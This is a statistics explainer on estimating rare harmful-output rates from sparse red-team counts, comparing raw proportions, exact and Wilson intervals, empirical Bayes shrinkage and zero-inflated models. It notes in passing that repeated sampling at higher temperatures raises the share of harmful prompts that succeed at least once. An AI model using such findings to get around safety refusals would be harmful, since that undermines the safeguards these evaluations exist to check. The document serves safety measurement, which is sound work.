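# Estimating rare harmful-output rates from sparse red-team counts: empirical Bayes shrinkage and zero-inflated models against raw proportions

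## What does a red-team count measure, and where does the raw proportion fail?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its failures before other people do. With a language model, the attack is usually a prompt. A tester asks for something the model should refuse, such as help with a fraud, and examines the response. Companies and researchers first did this to collect examples of bad behaviour, and many still do. Increasingly, they also sort the requests by kind of harm, try each kind a number of times, and publish the share of attempts that worked as an "attack success rate". Readers use these rates to decide which of two models is safer, or whether a fix has helped.

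Raw proportions often rest on very small counts. Suppose a tester sends twenty prompts about fraud and twenty about self-harm, and gets no harmful responses about fraud and one about self-harm. The raw failure rates are 0% and 5%, but twenty prompts are too few to estimate either rate precisely. Empirical Bayes shrinkage uses all the categories to estimate how failure rates vary, then moves each category's estimate towards what is typical across them. Zero-inflated models also allow for a group of categories in which the failure never happens. Whether these methods are more accurate than raw proportions depends on what the tester wants to estimate.

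### Attempts, hits and the binomial model

An attempt is one adversarial prompt and the model's response to it. A judge, which may be a person, a keyword rule or another language model, decides whether the response is harmful. If it is, the attempt is a hit. Prompts meant to elicit the same kind of harm form a category, and each category has its own count of hits. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming as measurement, recommends a written test specification that fixes the categories, the minimum number of prompts in each and the scoring rules. The minimum can be low. One published test set, for example, has ten prompts in each of 16 categories.

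The failure rate of a category, written p, is the unknown probability that an attempt in it yields a hit. It is tempting to think of p as a property of the model, like its size. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that it is not: a different way of attacking, scoring or sampling changes the number while the model stays the same. A stricter judge, for instance, raises p by counting borderline responses. So a failure rate always belongs to a model under a stated way of attacking and judging. (Judges also make mistakes, which is a separate problem.)

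If a tester makes n attempts, each with the same probability p of a hit and none affecting the others, the number of hits X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n attempts are hits. For x = 0 the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that no attempt produces harm. The raw proportion, X/n, is the obvious estimate of p.

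### Four things a tester may want to know

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) stresses the difference between the number a test produces and the quantity it is supposed to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. Red-team reports tend to blur the two. A tester who asks how often a model fails may mean any of four estimands.

Red-team counts can be used to estimate the failure rate of each category, which a developer needs in order to decide what to repair, and the model's overall rate, which is an average of the category rates weighted by how much each kind of request matters. The overall rate is much easier to estimate. Suppose a test makes ten attempts in each of 16 categories, and the true failure rate is 1% in every category. The raw proportion then has a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points for a single category, but 0.8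 points for all 160 attempts together. Typically, one or two categories will show a failure, and so a raw proportion of 10%, while the rest show zero. A reader would naturally conclude that the model is weaker in those one or two categories, though all 16 have the same true rate.

A tester may instead want the chance of at least one harmful response in many attempts, since a determined attacker does not stop after one refusal. For a prompt with rate p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ over N attempts. Its average over the harmful requests in a test set is called ASR@N, the share of requests that yield at least one harmful response in N attempts. The chance can be large even when p is small. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1% rate has a 0.98 probability of yielding at least one harmful response in 392 attempts. They chose 392 because an earlier study had compared two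 attack methods using rates that estimate different things. It reported 0.89 for one method, counting a prompt as broken if the best of 392 responses was harmful, and 0.31 for the other, judged on a single response per prompt.

ASR@N also depends on how the rates vary across requests, which an average conceals. If each of a hundred requests has a 1% rate, about 63 of them will have yielded a hit after 100 attempts apiece. If ten have a 10% rate and the rest have a rate of zero, the average is still 1%, but only about ten will ever yield a hit. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect in real models. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts from two Llama 2 chat models under each of 49 sampling settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, where sampling is most random. But the share of prompts with at least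 one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random, because more prompts moved from a rate of practically zero to a slightly larger one.

The last of the four purposes is to rank models from safest to least safe. An estimator that doubled every rate would still rank them correctly, though it would be useless for the other three purposes. The ranking can also depend on which rate is used. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful queries, without any special attack, to five models and sampled 10,000 responses to each query. When they took only the single most predictable response, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful output on 1.6% of the queries. After 10,000 samples per query, the shares were 74.0% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen. Llama looked safer at small numbers of samples, but the order reversed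 after about 1,000 per query.

A single set of estimates may not serve all these purposes equally well. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) describes a "triple-goal" procedure that Shen and Louis proposed in 1998 for collections of related rates. The procedure estimates the distribution of the rates, then their ranks, and finally assigns each unit a value consistent with both.

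### What division does well

Some vocabulary makes "closer to the truth" exact. Imagine a tester repeating the same test many times on the same model and writing down the estimate each time. The bias of the estimator is the average of those estimates minus the true rate. Its variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Its mean squared error is their average squared distance from the true rate, and a line of algebra shows that

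mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The raw proportion is an unbiased estimate of the true rate p, meaning that its average over repeated tests equals p. This holds without any assumption about how one category relates to another. The variance of the proportion is p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks as the number of attempts n grows. At a true rate of 1%, 2,000 attempts give a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, which leaves little for a more complex method to improve.

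The raw proportion is unbiased only if the tester fixes the number of attempts beforehand. If the tester instead keeps going until the first hit and then divides one by the number of attempts, the estimate will average 15.8% when the true rate is 5%. According to *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (Chang, 2026), ordinary uncertainty intervals also fail when the decision to stop depends on the data, so the tester needs intervals that remain valid at any stopping time.

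With 20 attempts and a true rate of 1%, the raw proportion has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the rate being estimated. All of its mean squared error is variance, so a biased estimator can easily have a lower error. Answering "2%" for every category, regardless of the data, would give a fifth of the raw proportion's mean squared error here, but four times its error in a category with a true rate of 20%. Even a mild adjustment can make the estimate worse. A common textbook remedy adds half a hit and half a miss to each count, so that 0 of 20 becomes 2.4%. At a true rate of 1% this doubles the mean squared error, because it pulls estimates towards one half, far from the rates of rare failures. Bias is worth accepting only if it pulls estimates towards the true rates, which requires some information about where those rates lie.

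### None in twenty, one in twenty

A category with a 1% failure rate gives 0 hits in 20 attempts 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ = 0.818), and a category with a 5% rate does so 36% of the time. The raw proportion is zero in both cases, so it often fails to show a fivefold difference in risk. If two models had these rates on the same kind of request, testing each with 20 attempts would rank them correctly 57% of the time, tie them 36% of the time, and reverse them 7% of the time.

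What a run of zeros does support is an upper limit. The reasoning is to ask how large p could be before a clean run of n attempts became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the limit is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 20, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of p = 13.9%. Twenty attempts with no successes are therefore still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a category in which one attempt in eight succeeds. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". The rule gives 15% for 20 attempts, which is a little too high, and 1% for 300, which is almost exact.

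Medicine has used this rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety practice, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, while Kaur credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with stating it formally in 1983. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns reviewers not to conclude that a treatment is harmless because a trial observed no adverse events, and tells them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm as well as how many patients it followed. A red-teamer should likewise ask how thoroughly the judge checked for harmful outputs and how many attempts were made.

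Engineers also use the formula in reverse, to work out how many trials a test needs. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) explains that showing a failure rate is below 5% with 95% confidence requires ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) trials with no failures, which rounds up to 59. Chang gives figures of 299 trials for a limit of 1% and 598 for 0.5%. These figures apply only if there are no hits, and a category with ten or twenty prompts is far too small to reach any of them. A whole test set with no hits may be large enough to establish such a limit for the overall rate, but not for each category.

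One hit in 20 is hardly more informative. The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson derived from the binomial distribution in 1934, contains every value of p that the observed count does not clearly contradict. For 1 of 20 at the 95% level, it runs from about 0.1% to 25%, so the failure could be rare enough that an ordinary user might never meet it, or it could happen in one of every four tries. Single hits also make these intervals jump. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the exact interval to sampled model outputs, reports that the lower bound stayed at zero while no harmful output appeared, and that the bounds changed abruptly in a setting where four did.

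### Why the usual error bars break down

Most published error bars use a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the raw proportion and the square root is its estimated standard error. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that language-model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points should not use error bars based on this theorem.

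The recipe fails at low counts because it estimates the standard error from p̂. With no hits, p̂ and the estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval has no width and the result looks certain even though the tester has seen no hits. With one hit, the interval includes negative rates, which are impossible. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in the results of real models on a 20-question benchmark of tool use. The table compares the recipe with three alternatives at the counts a red-teamer is likely to have.

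| 95% two-sided interval | 0 hits in 20 | 1 hit in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Wilson score | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% |

(The exact limit for no hits is 16.8% here and not 13.9% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at each end.)

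Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation did so 92.5% of the time. Few of these simulations involved rare failures, because the true rates were drawn evenly from the whole range between 0 and 1. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) examines low rates and shows that, at a true rate of 1% and 24 attempts, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate 21.4% of the time. This is the chance of seeing at least one hit in 24 attempts, since with no hits the interval collapses to zero and misses the true rate.

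Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Bayesian one, and find the exact interval somewhat wider than necessary. In a simulation more relevant to categories, they grouped questions into tasks, gave each task its own success rate, and estimated the model's overall performance. Only a Bayesian method that represented the grouping achieved the right coverage at every sample size. The test favoured that method because the data came from the same family of models it assumed, and the target was the overall rate, not the rate of each task. They also could not see how best to use the normal approximation to build an interval for the chance of at least one success in K tries.

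Better intervals represent the uncertainty more accurately, but they do not make the estimate more precise. In the last three rows of the table, one hit in twenty leaves a range of more than twenty percentage points whichever method the tester uses. More attempts would narrow that range, but McGrath and Burke calculate that estimating a 1% rate to within 40% of its value (0.6% to 1.4%) takes about 2,400 attempts by the normal approximation and 3,300 by the exact method. For 16 categories, even the smaller figure comes to more than 38,000 attempts per model. A tester who cannot run that many can still use the counts in the other categories as some evidence about a sparse one.

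## How does empirical Bayes shrinkage estimate rates from zeros and ones?

Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts in each of 100 categories and gets no hits in 84 categories, one hit in each of 12, two in each of three, and five in the last. The raw proportions are 0%, 5%, 10% and 25%, and the overall rate is 23 hits in 2,000 attempts, or 1.15%. A failure rate of exactly 0% is hard to believe for 84 categories, but a category's zero hits alone don't provide a better estimate.

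The other categories do provide some information. If we hide one random attempt in every category, we can select the categories whose other 19 attempts are clean. All 84 categories without hits qualify. A category with one hit qualifies only if the hidden attempt is the hit, which happens one time in 20, so on average 0.6 of the 12 qualify. The hidden attempt is therefore a hit in about 0.6 of 84.6 categories, or 0.7%. If we instead select the categories with exactly one hit among their 19 visible attempts, we get 11.7 on average. The hidden attempt is a hit in 0.3 of these, or 2.6%, although the raw proportion of 1 in 19 is 5.3%. Pooling the counts raises the estimate for a clean category and lowers it for a category with one hit. This is shrinkage, and so far it has needed no assumption about how failure rates vary.

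### Robbins, Stein and eighteen baseball players

Robbins published this calculation as a formula in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956), leaving out the last attempt instead of a random one. Bayes's rule combines a category's count with a prior, which here is the distribution of failure rates across categories. This gives the posterior mean, the average failure rate among categories with that count. Normally the analyst has to supply the prior, but Robbins showed how to get the posterior mean from the pooled counts without knowing the prior. He called this approach empirical Bayes.

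His formula needs a great many categories. In the example no category has three hits, so the formula estimates a failure rate of 0% for a category with two hits in 19 attempts. It estimates 100% for four hits in 19, because the only category that could show four hits with one attempt covered has five in total, so the covered attempt must be a hit. Later methods smooth out such jumps by assuming more about the prior.

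*Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean* (Stein, 1956) considers several unknown quantities, each measured once with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The usual estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Stein proved that with three or more quantities, another estimator has a lower total expected squared error, whatever the true values are. With k quantities, noise makes the sum of the squared measurements exceed the sum of the squared true values by about k on average, so the measurements as a group lie too far from zero, or from any other point chosen in advance. In 1961, Stein and his student Willard James gave a shrinkage estimator that corrects for this by multiplying every measurement by 1 − (k − 2)/S, where S is the sum of the squared measurements.

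Few people used Stein's correction. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, recall the statistician John Tukey telling a meeting in 1972 that its gains would not exceed ten percent in practice. In reply, they took the batting averages of 18 baseball players, which are raw proportions of successes, after each player's first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season. They moved each average about four-fifths of the way towards the group's average and used the result to predict the rest of the season. The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, measured on a scale that gives all the players about the same variance. The shrunken prediction was closer for 15 of the 18 players. Efron and Morris also explained Stein's correction as an empirical Bayes estimate with a normal prior, which joined the two lines of work.

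### Why the other categories are relevant

One player's results can improve the prediction for another, which seems odd. Robbins addressed this in what he called compound decision theory, a few years before he coined the name empirical Bayes. He introduced the theory at a symposium in Berkeley in 1950, according to Zhang's *Compound Decision Theory and Empirical Bayes Methods* (2003).

His original example, retold in Koenker and Gu's *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024), has many hidden values, each either −1 or +1, and one noisy measurement of each. Guessing from the sign of the measurement is wrong 15.9% of the time. But if most measurements are positive, then most hidden values are probably +1, and a slightly negative measurement is more likely to come from a +1 than from a −1. When three-quarters of the hidden values are +1, moving the cutoff below zero reduces the error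 by about 20 percent. Choosing that cutoff takes many measurements, because a single one can't show what share of the hidden values are +1.

The general result concerns rules that apply one function to every category, so that two categories with the same count get the same estimate. Statisticians call such rules separable. Write δ(x) for the estimate the rule gives to a count of x, and p₁, …, p_N for the true failure rates of the N categories. The expected squared error, averaged over the categories, is

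(1/N) · Σᵢ Σₓ P(x | pᵢ) · (δ(x) − pᵢ)².

Each count x can be dealt with separately. The value of δ(x) that makes its part of the sum smallest is

δ(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ · P(x | pᵢ) / Σᵢ P(x | pᵢ),

which is the average of the true rates, weighted by how readily each would produce the count x. This is also the posterior mean under a prior that puts a weight of 1/N on each true rate. In words, the separable rule with the lowest total error over many similar problems is the Bayes rule for the actual distribution of true rates. The rates can be fixed numbers that nobody drew at random from anything. Restricting attention to separable rules costs little, too. *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2026) explains that it is enough to compete with the best of them, even if the alternative is a rule that looks at all the data at once but treats every unit alike.

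Nobody knows the true rates, so the tester has to estimate their distribution, which adds some error. Efron (2019), in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, measured this added error in a simulation of 1,500 noisy measurements whose true values fell into two clusters. The raw measurements had an average squared error of 1. A rule that used the true distribution had an error of 0.563, and one that estimated the distribution from the data had an error of 0.571. With 150 measurements, which is closer to the size of a red-team test, the estimated rule would have an error of about 0.64 and so keep most of the improvement over the raw measurements.

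Robbins wrote that the pooled problems can be unrelated, with one observation coming from a butterfly in Ecuador and another from the temperature of a star. He is right about the total error, provided the measurements have the same kind of noise. But Efron points out that an insurance actuary who is happy to pool traffic accidents with flood claims when planning next year's rates would not want to mix them when judging a single claim. A red-team report usually makes statements about single categories, so the tester has to consider whether the pooled categories are related.

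### The beta-binomial model

With 20 attempts per category, even an unlimited number of categories would not fully determine the prior. The probability of each count depends on the prior only through the averages of p, p² and so on up to p²⁰, so two priors that agree on these averages produce the same distribution of counts. Chen and Lei (2025) note in *Compound Estimation for Binomials* that this leaves the prior only partially identified, which is usually not the case when the noise is normal. The common solution is to assume a family of priors and fit a member of it to the data.

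For rates between 0 and 1 the usual family is the beta distribution. Its density is proportional to

p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1),

where α and β are positive numbers. The mean is α/(α + β), and the larger the sum α + β, the more tightly the rates cluster around it. When α is below 1, the density rises steeply towards zero, which suits a test in which most categories almost never fail.

Bayes's rule multiplies the prior density by the binomial probability of x hits, which is proportional to pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, and the exponents add up:

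p^(α+x−1) · (1 − p)^(β+n−x−1).

This is another beta distribution, with α + x in place of α and β + n − x in place of β. Its mean is the new estimate of the category's failure rate:

posterior mean = (α + x)/(α + β + n).

The formula works as if the tester had already made α + β attempts in the category and seen α hits. (Neither number has to be whole.) It can also be written as a weighted average,

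posterior mean = w · x/n + (1 − w) · α/(α + β), where w = n/(n + α + β).

The first term contains the raw proportion and the second contains the prior mean. As the number of attempts grows, w approaches 1 and the prior has less influence. The estimate stays close to the prior mean when there are few attempts or when rates hardly vary between categories.

### Fitting the prior

What makes the method empirical is that α and β come from the counts. The quickest way is to match moments, which means choosing the α and β that reproduce the mean and variance of the observed counts. Write m for the prior mean, α/(α + β). If every category had the same failure rate m, the counts would have variance n · m(1 − m). Under the beta-binomial model, their variance is larger by the factor

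R = (α + β + n)/(α + β + 1).

Solving for the sum gives α + β = (n − R)/(R − 1).

In the example, m is 0.0115, so a single shared rate would give the counts a variance of 0.227. Their actual variance is 0.442, which makes R equal to 1.94 and α + β equal to 19.17. Multiplying this sum by m gives α = 0.22, which leaves β = 18.95. The prior therefore counts for about as much as the 20 real attempts, and w is 0.51. This means that 51% of the variance in the raw proportions comes from real differences between categories, and the rest comes from chance.

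Maximum likelihood uses the whole list of counts instead of only their mean and variance. Under the model, a category has x hits with probability

P(X = x) = C(n, x) · B(α + x, β + n − x)/B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density integrate to one. A computer multiplies these probabilities over all the categories and searches for the α and β that make the product largest. For the example it finds α = 0.29 and β = 24.5, which shrinks the estimates a little harder.

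| Hits in 20 attempts | Categories | Raw proportion | Posterior mean, fitted by moments | Posterior mean, fitted by maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 0% | 0.56% | 0.64% |
| 1 | 12 | 5% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 10% | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 25% | 13.3% | 11.8% |

Both fits estimate a rate near 0.6% for a category with no hits, close to the 0.7% that came from covering up one attempt. The estimates for one or two hits are also close. But the fits depend heavily on the single category with five hits. If it had shown only two, matching moments would have given α + β = 84, and the estimate for a category with one hit would have been 1.8% instead of 3.1%. The 23 hits across a hundred categories give a fairly precise estimate of the average rate but a much less precise estimate of how far the rates spread.

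Either method can fail. If the counts vary no more than they would under a single shared rate, R is 1 or less and the moment formula gives no usable answer. The tester then has no evidence that the categories differ and can give them all the overall rate. A single category is not enough for either method. Nguyen, Pal and Dang (2026), in *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method*, prove that with one binomial count the likelihood has no maximum at any finite, positive α and β. The likelihood keeps rising as the prior concentrates at the raw proportion, so the resulting estimate is the raw proportion, with no shrinkage.

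The formula also handles unequal numbers of attempts, since each category gets its own n. With the prior fitted by moments, the estimated rate after zero failures is 0.9% for 5 attempts, 0.56% for 20 and 0.19% for 100, while the raw proportion is 0% in all three cases. This only works if the number of attempts is unrelated to the failure rate. In simulations with beta-distributed rates, *Optimal shrinkage estimation of mean parameters in family of distributions* (2016) found that empirical Bayes estimators approached the best achievable error faster than their competitors as long as the rates were independent of the number of trials. When units with many trials tended to have low rates and those with few trials had high ones, the empirical Bayes estimators did much worse than competitors that did not rely on such a prior. A red-teamer who keeps trying wherever the model looks weak creates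 a similar link, except that the categories with many attempts tend to have high rates.

### How much error shrinkage removes

If the prior is right, the reduction in error has a simple formula. Write s for α + β. The error of the posterior mean is

w · (x/n − p) + (1 − w) · (m − p).

For a category with rate p, the first part averages zero over repeated tests, so when the error is squared the cross term averages zero as well. Write V for the average of p(1 − p) over the prior. The raw proportion has an expected squared error of V/n, and the posterior mean has

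w² · V/n + (1 − w)² · Var(p).

A beta distribution has Var(p) = V/s. Putting in w = n/(n + s) and 1 − w = s/(n + s) gives

V · (n + s)/(n + s)² = V/(n + s).

Dividing by the error of the raw proportion leaves

n/(n + s) = n/(n + α + β).

In the example, the ratio is 20/39.17, or 0.51, so shrinkage removes about half of the expected squared error. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) falls from 2.3 percentage points to 1.7. Raw proportions would need 39 attempts per category instead of 20 to be as accurate. Estimating 1.15% for every category, whatever its count, would do slightly worse than raw proportions because s is slightly less than n. Shrinkage does better than either because it combines two sources of information that are about equally good. Robbins found a ratio of the same kind for Poisson counts, and in his numerical example the error fell to one-eleventh.

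These ratios assume that the tester knows α and β. Estimating them adds error, as in Efron's simulation, and with so few hits the added error could be considerable.

None of this improves the estimate of the model's overall failure rate. When all categories have the same number of attempts, matching moments sets the prior mean equal to the raw overall rate, so the raw proportions and the shrunken estimates both average 1.15%. Shrinkage moves percentage points from the categories with hits to those without. With the maximum-likelihood fit, the average is 1.152%, and the difference from the raw rate can be larger when categories have unequal numbers of attempts. Chen and Lei argue that such a mismatch can cause trouble in court or before a regulator, where someone may compare the unit-level estimates with the published total. They propose a shrinkage estimator whose average, weighted by the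 number of attempts, always equals the raw overall rate.

Stein's guarantee does not hold for rates, either. For normal measurements, shrinkage lowers the total expected error whatever the true values are. No estimator does this for several binomial rates, as Nguyen and colleagues note, citing a 1971 result by Johnson. For example, if every category either always fails or never does, the raw proportions are exactly right, and any pull towards the average makes them worse. Shrinking failure rates therefore relies on the true rates being reasonably close together compared with the noise in the counts. The counts give some evidence of whether they are, but cannot guarantee that shrinkage will reduce the error.

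### The harm to unusually bad categories

A lower total error can hide a large error in one place, and in red-teaming that place is likely to be the one that matters most. Suppose one of the 100 categories has a true failure rate of 25%. With the fitted prior held fixed, its estimate will average

0.51 × 25% + 0.49 × 1.15% = 13.3%,

which is little more than half the truth. The squared bias is 0.0136 and the variance is 0.0024, so the mean squared error is 0.016. The raw proportion has no bias and a variance of 0.25 × 0.75/20, or 0.009. For this category shrinkage makes the error about 70% larger.

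Shrinkage is more accurate than the raw proportion for true rates between roughly 0.1% and 15%, and less accurate outside that range. The loss is trivial at the low end, where a category that never fails gets an estimate of 0.56% instead of 0%. The loss matters above 15%, because developers run red-team tests largely to find categories with such high rates. The fitted prior puts only about one category in 250 above 15%, so these categories hardly affect the average error.

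In his first paper, Stein calculated that shrinking k quantities can, in the worst case, raise the mean squared error of a single one from 1 to about k/4, which he wrote "may be intolerable" for some purposes. The damage is usually milder. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter by Efron, reports a simulation with ten true values, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Shrinkage reduced the error for each of the nine but nearly doubled it for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04. The total error fell from 10.12 to 8.13.

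A tester doesn't know in advance which categories have a true rate of 25%, only that a category had five hits in 20 attempts. If the prior is right, the true rates of categories with five hits average 13.3%, because most of them are moderately bad categories that had an unlucky run. An estimate of 13.3% is therefore correct on average for categories whose raw proportion is 25%, even though it is too low on average for those whose true rate is 25%. This defense of shrinkage is valid, but it depends entirely on the prior being right about high rates, and in the example a single category provides nearly all the evidence about those. A tester who suspects that a few categories fail for reasons the others don't share has good grounds to distrust it.

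The simplest precaution is to limit how far shrinkage can move an estimate, which Efron and Morris call a limited-translation rule. They had included Roberto Clemente among their 18 players because he was known to be exceptionally good. He began at .400 and finished the season at .346. Full shrinkage predicted .290, while one version of the limited rule predicted .351. That version also reduced the largest expected error for any single player from 4.60 to 1.52, and it kept 80 percent of the overall reduction in error from full shrinkage. The worst prediction was for Thurman Munson, who began at .178 and then hit .316, and limiting the shrinkage made that prediction worse.

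The same limit on shrinkage can be applied to the red-team counts. A reasonable choice is to move each estimate by at most one standard error at the overall rate, which for 20 attempts is 2.4 percentage points. The estimates for zero and one hit do not change, since shrinkage moved them by less than that. Two hits now give 7.6% instead of 5.7%, and five hits give 22.6% instead of 13.3%. For a category with a true rate of 25%, the mean squared error drops from 0.016 to about 0.010, close to that of the raw proportion. If the fitted prior is right, the limited rule still keeps about two-thirds of the gain from shrinkage. That looks like a good trade when missing a bad category is the worse mistake.

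Another remedy is to use a prior with heavier tails, which gives extreme values more probability. A beta prior pulls every raw proportion the same fraction of the way towards the mean, however far out it lies. Koenker and Gu compare several heavier-tailed priors for normal measurements and show that a Cauchy prior shrinks small values very strongly and large ones hardly at all. They also mention a Student prior for large collections of online experiments, with the heaviness of its tails estimated from the data. For red-team counts, such a prior would leave a category with five hits nearer to 25% while still pulling single hits down. But Koenker and Gu warn that choosing the form of the prior takes "a leap of Bayesian faith", and 100 categories with one large count can provide little information about the tail. Zero-inflated and nonparametric priors relax the beta shape in other ways.

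Testers often know something about a category besides its count, so they don't have to shrink every rate towards the same number. Efron's chapter illustrates this with the kidney function of 157 volunteers, which declines with age. It makes more sense to shrink a 55-year-old's score towards the value expected at 55 than towards the average for all ages. A red-teamer could similarly predict a category's rate from the failure rate of an earlier version of the model, or from the type of harm, and shrink towards that prediction. If the prediction for the bad category were 20% and the weight stayed at 0.51, five hits in 20 would give an estimate of 22.6%.

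Chen and Lei's estimator is built along these lines. For category i it is

λ₁ · (raw proportion) + (1 − λ₁) · (overall rate) + λ₂ · (prediction for i − average prediction),

where the prediction can come from any machine-learning model. The last term averages zero over all attempts, which is what keeps the estimates consistent with the overall rate. The method needs no prior. It chooses λ₁ and λ₂ to minimise an estimate of the average squared error, computed from the binomial counts themselves, and it requires at least two attempts in every category. Chen and Lei prove that as the number of categories grows, the error of the resulting estimates approaches that of the best possible λ₁ and λ₂, under conditions that include the prediction model itself becoming accurate. The prediction protects an unusually bad category only if something about the category, other than its own few hits, marks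 it as bad.

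## Can a zero-inflated model tell an impossible failure from a rare one?

A beta prior gives every category a failure rate above zero, but some failures may be impossible. A model that outputs only text can't produce a forbidden image, so ten thousand attempts to get one would all be clean. A zero-inflated model allows for this by adding a group of categories whose failure rate is exactly zero. A clean count from that group is called a structural zero, while a clean count from a category that could have failed is a sampling zero. *Modeling County-Level Rare Disease Prevalence Using Bayesian Hierarchical Sampling Weighted Zero-Inflated Regression* draws the same distinction for health surveys, where a county with no cases in the sample may have no patients or may have patients the sample missed.

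Both read "0 of 20" in a red-team report, so any separation has to come from the model.

### Adding a group at zero

The general form goes back to the statistician Lambert, according to *ZIBGLMM*, a paper on combining medical studies in which nobody had the event of interest. Write π for the share of categories with a rate of zero, and f(x) for the probability of x hits in the remaining categories, which can be called vulnerable. Then

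P(X = 0) = π + (1 − π) · f(0),

P(X = x) = (1 − π) · f(x) for x above zero.

The choice of f gives the model its name. If λ is the expected number of hits in a vulnerable category, q its failure rate, and α and β the parameters of a beta distribution, the probability of a clean count is:

| Model | Probability of no hits in n attempts |
|---|---|
| Zero-inflated Poisson | π + (1 − π) · e^(−λ) |
| Zero-inflated binomial | π + (1 − π) · (1 − q)ⁿ |
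| Zero-inflated beta-binomial | π + (1 − π) · [β(β + 1)…(β + n − 1)] / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)…(α + β + n − 1)] |

The Poisson version sets no upper limit on the number of hits, which matters little when hits are rare. The Poisson and binomial versions assume that all vulnerable categories have the same rate, while the beta-binomial version lets their rates vary.

Bayes's rule then gives the probability that a clean category is a structural zero:

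P(structural | X = 0) = π / [π + (1 − π) · f(0)].

A single hit reduces this probability to zero, provided that the judge was right about it.

The example with 100 categories and 20 attempts in each shows how a fit works. In it, 84 categories had no hits, 12 had one, three had two and one had five. The zero-inflated binomial assumes that a share π of categories can never fail and that the rest fail at rate q. Under this model, the average of the true rates is (1 − π)q and the average of their squares is (1 − π)q², so dividing the second by the first gives q. The average rate is 1.15%, as before. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives an unbiased estimate of the average square, which is the average of X(X − 1)/(n(n − 1)) for X hits in n attempts. Here it is 0.26/380 = 0.00068. The fit therefore gives a q of 5.9%, with 19% of categories vulnerable and 81%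 unable to fail. A category with no hits has a 93% chance of being unable to fail.

The model estimates a failure rate of 0.4% for a category with no hits and 5.9% for every other category, whether it had one hit or five. Because it gives all vulnerable categories a single rate, its estimates don't help a tester choose which of the categories with hits to repair.

### Many zeros are not evidence of structural zeros

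Eighty-four of the 100 categories are clean. To check whether that is more than chance would produce, we can compare it with the number of zeros a fitted model predicts, a method that *lots of zeros* (2019) explains with simulated data. If all 100 categories had a rate of 1.15%, about 79 would be clean (100 × 0.9885²⁰), give or take four. The beta-binomial model, fitted by moments, predicts 85. The observed count is close to both predictions, although neither model has any structural zeros.

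A single rate can't explain the category with five hits. At a rate of 1.15%, the chance of exactly five hits in 20 attempts is less than three in a million. The evidence that the rates vary comes mainly from the high counts.

A real excess of zeros over the beta-binomial prediction can be very small and take a lot of data to find. *Zero & N-inflated overdispersed binomial models for sum-constrained Poisson count processes* (2014) counts boys in 53,680 families with eight children. A beta-binomial model predicts 190 families with no boys, and there were 215. Adding extra groups at zero and eight boys raises the prediction to 219 and improves the AIC, a measure of fit that penalises additional parameters, by 7. An apparent excess may also disappear once the model includes what is already known about the units. *A generalized Poisson regression analysis of determinants of early neonatal mortality*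 points out that an ordinary count model can fit well if one of its variables identifies a group with a very low average. In red-teaming, such a variable might record which harms the developer specifically trained the AI model to refuse.

### Where the estimate of structural zeros comes from

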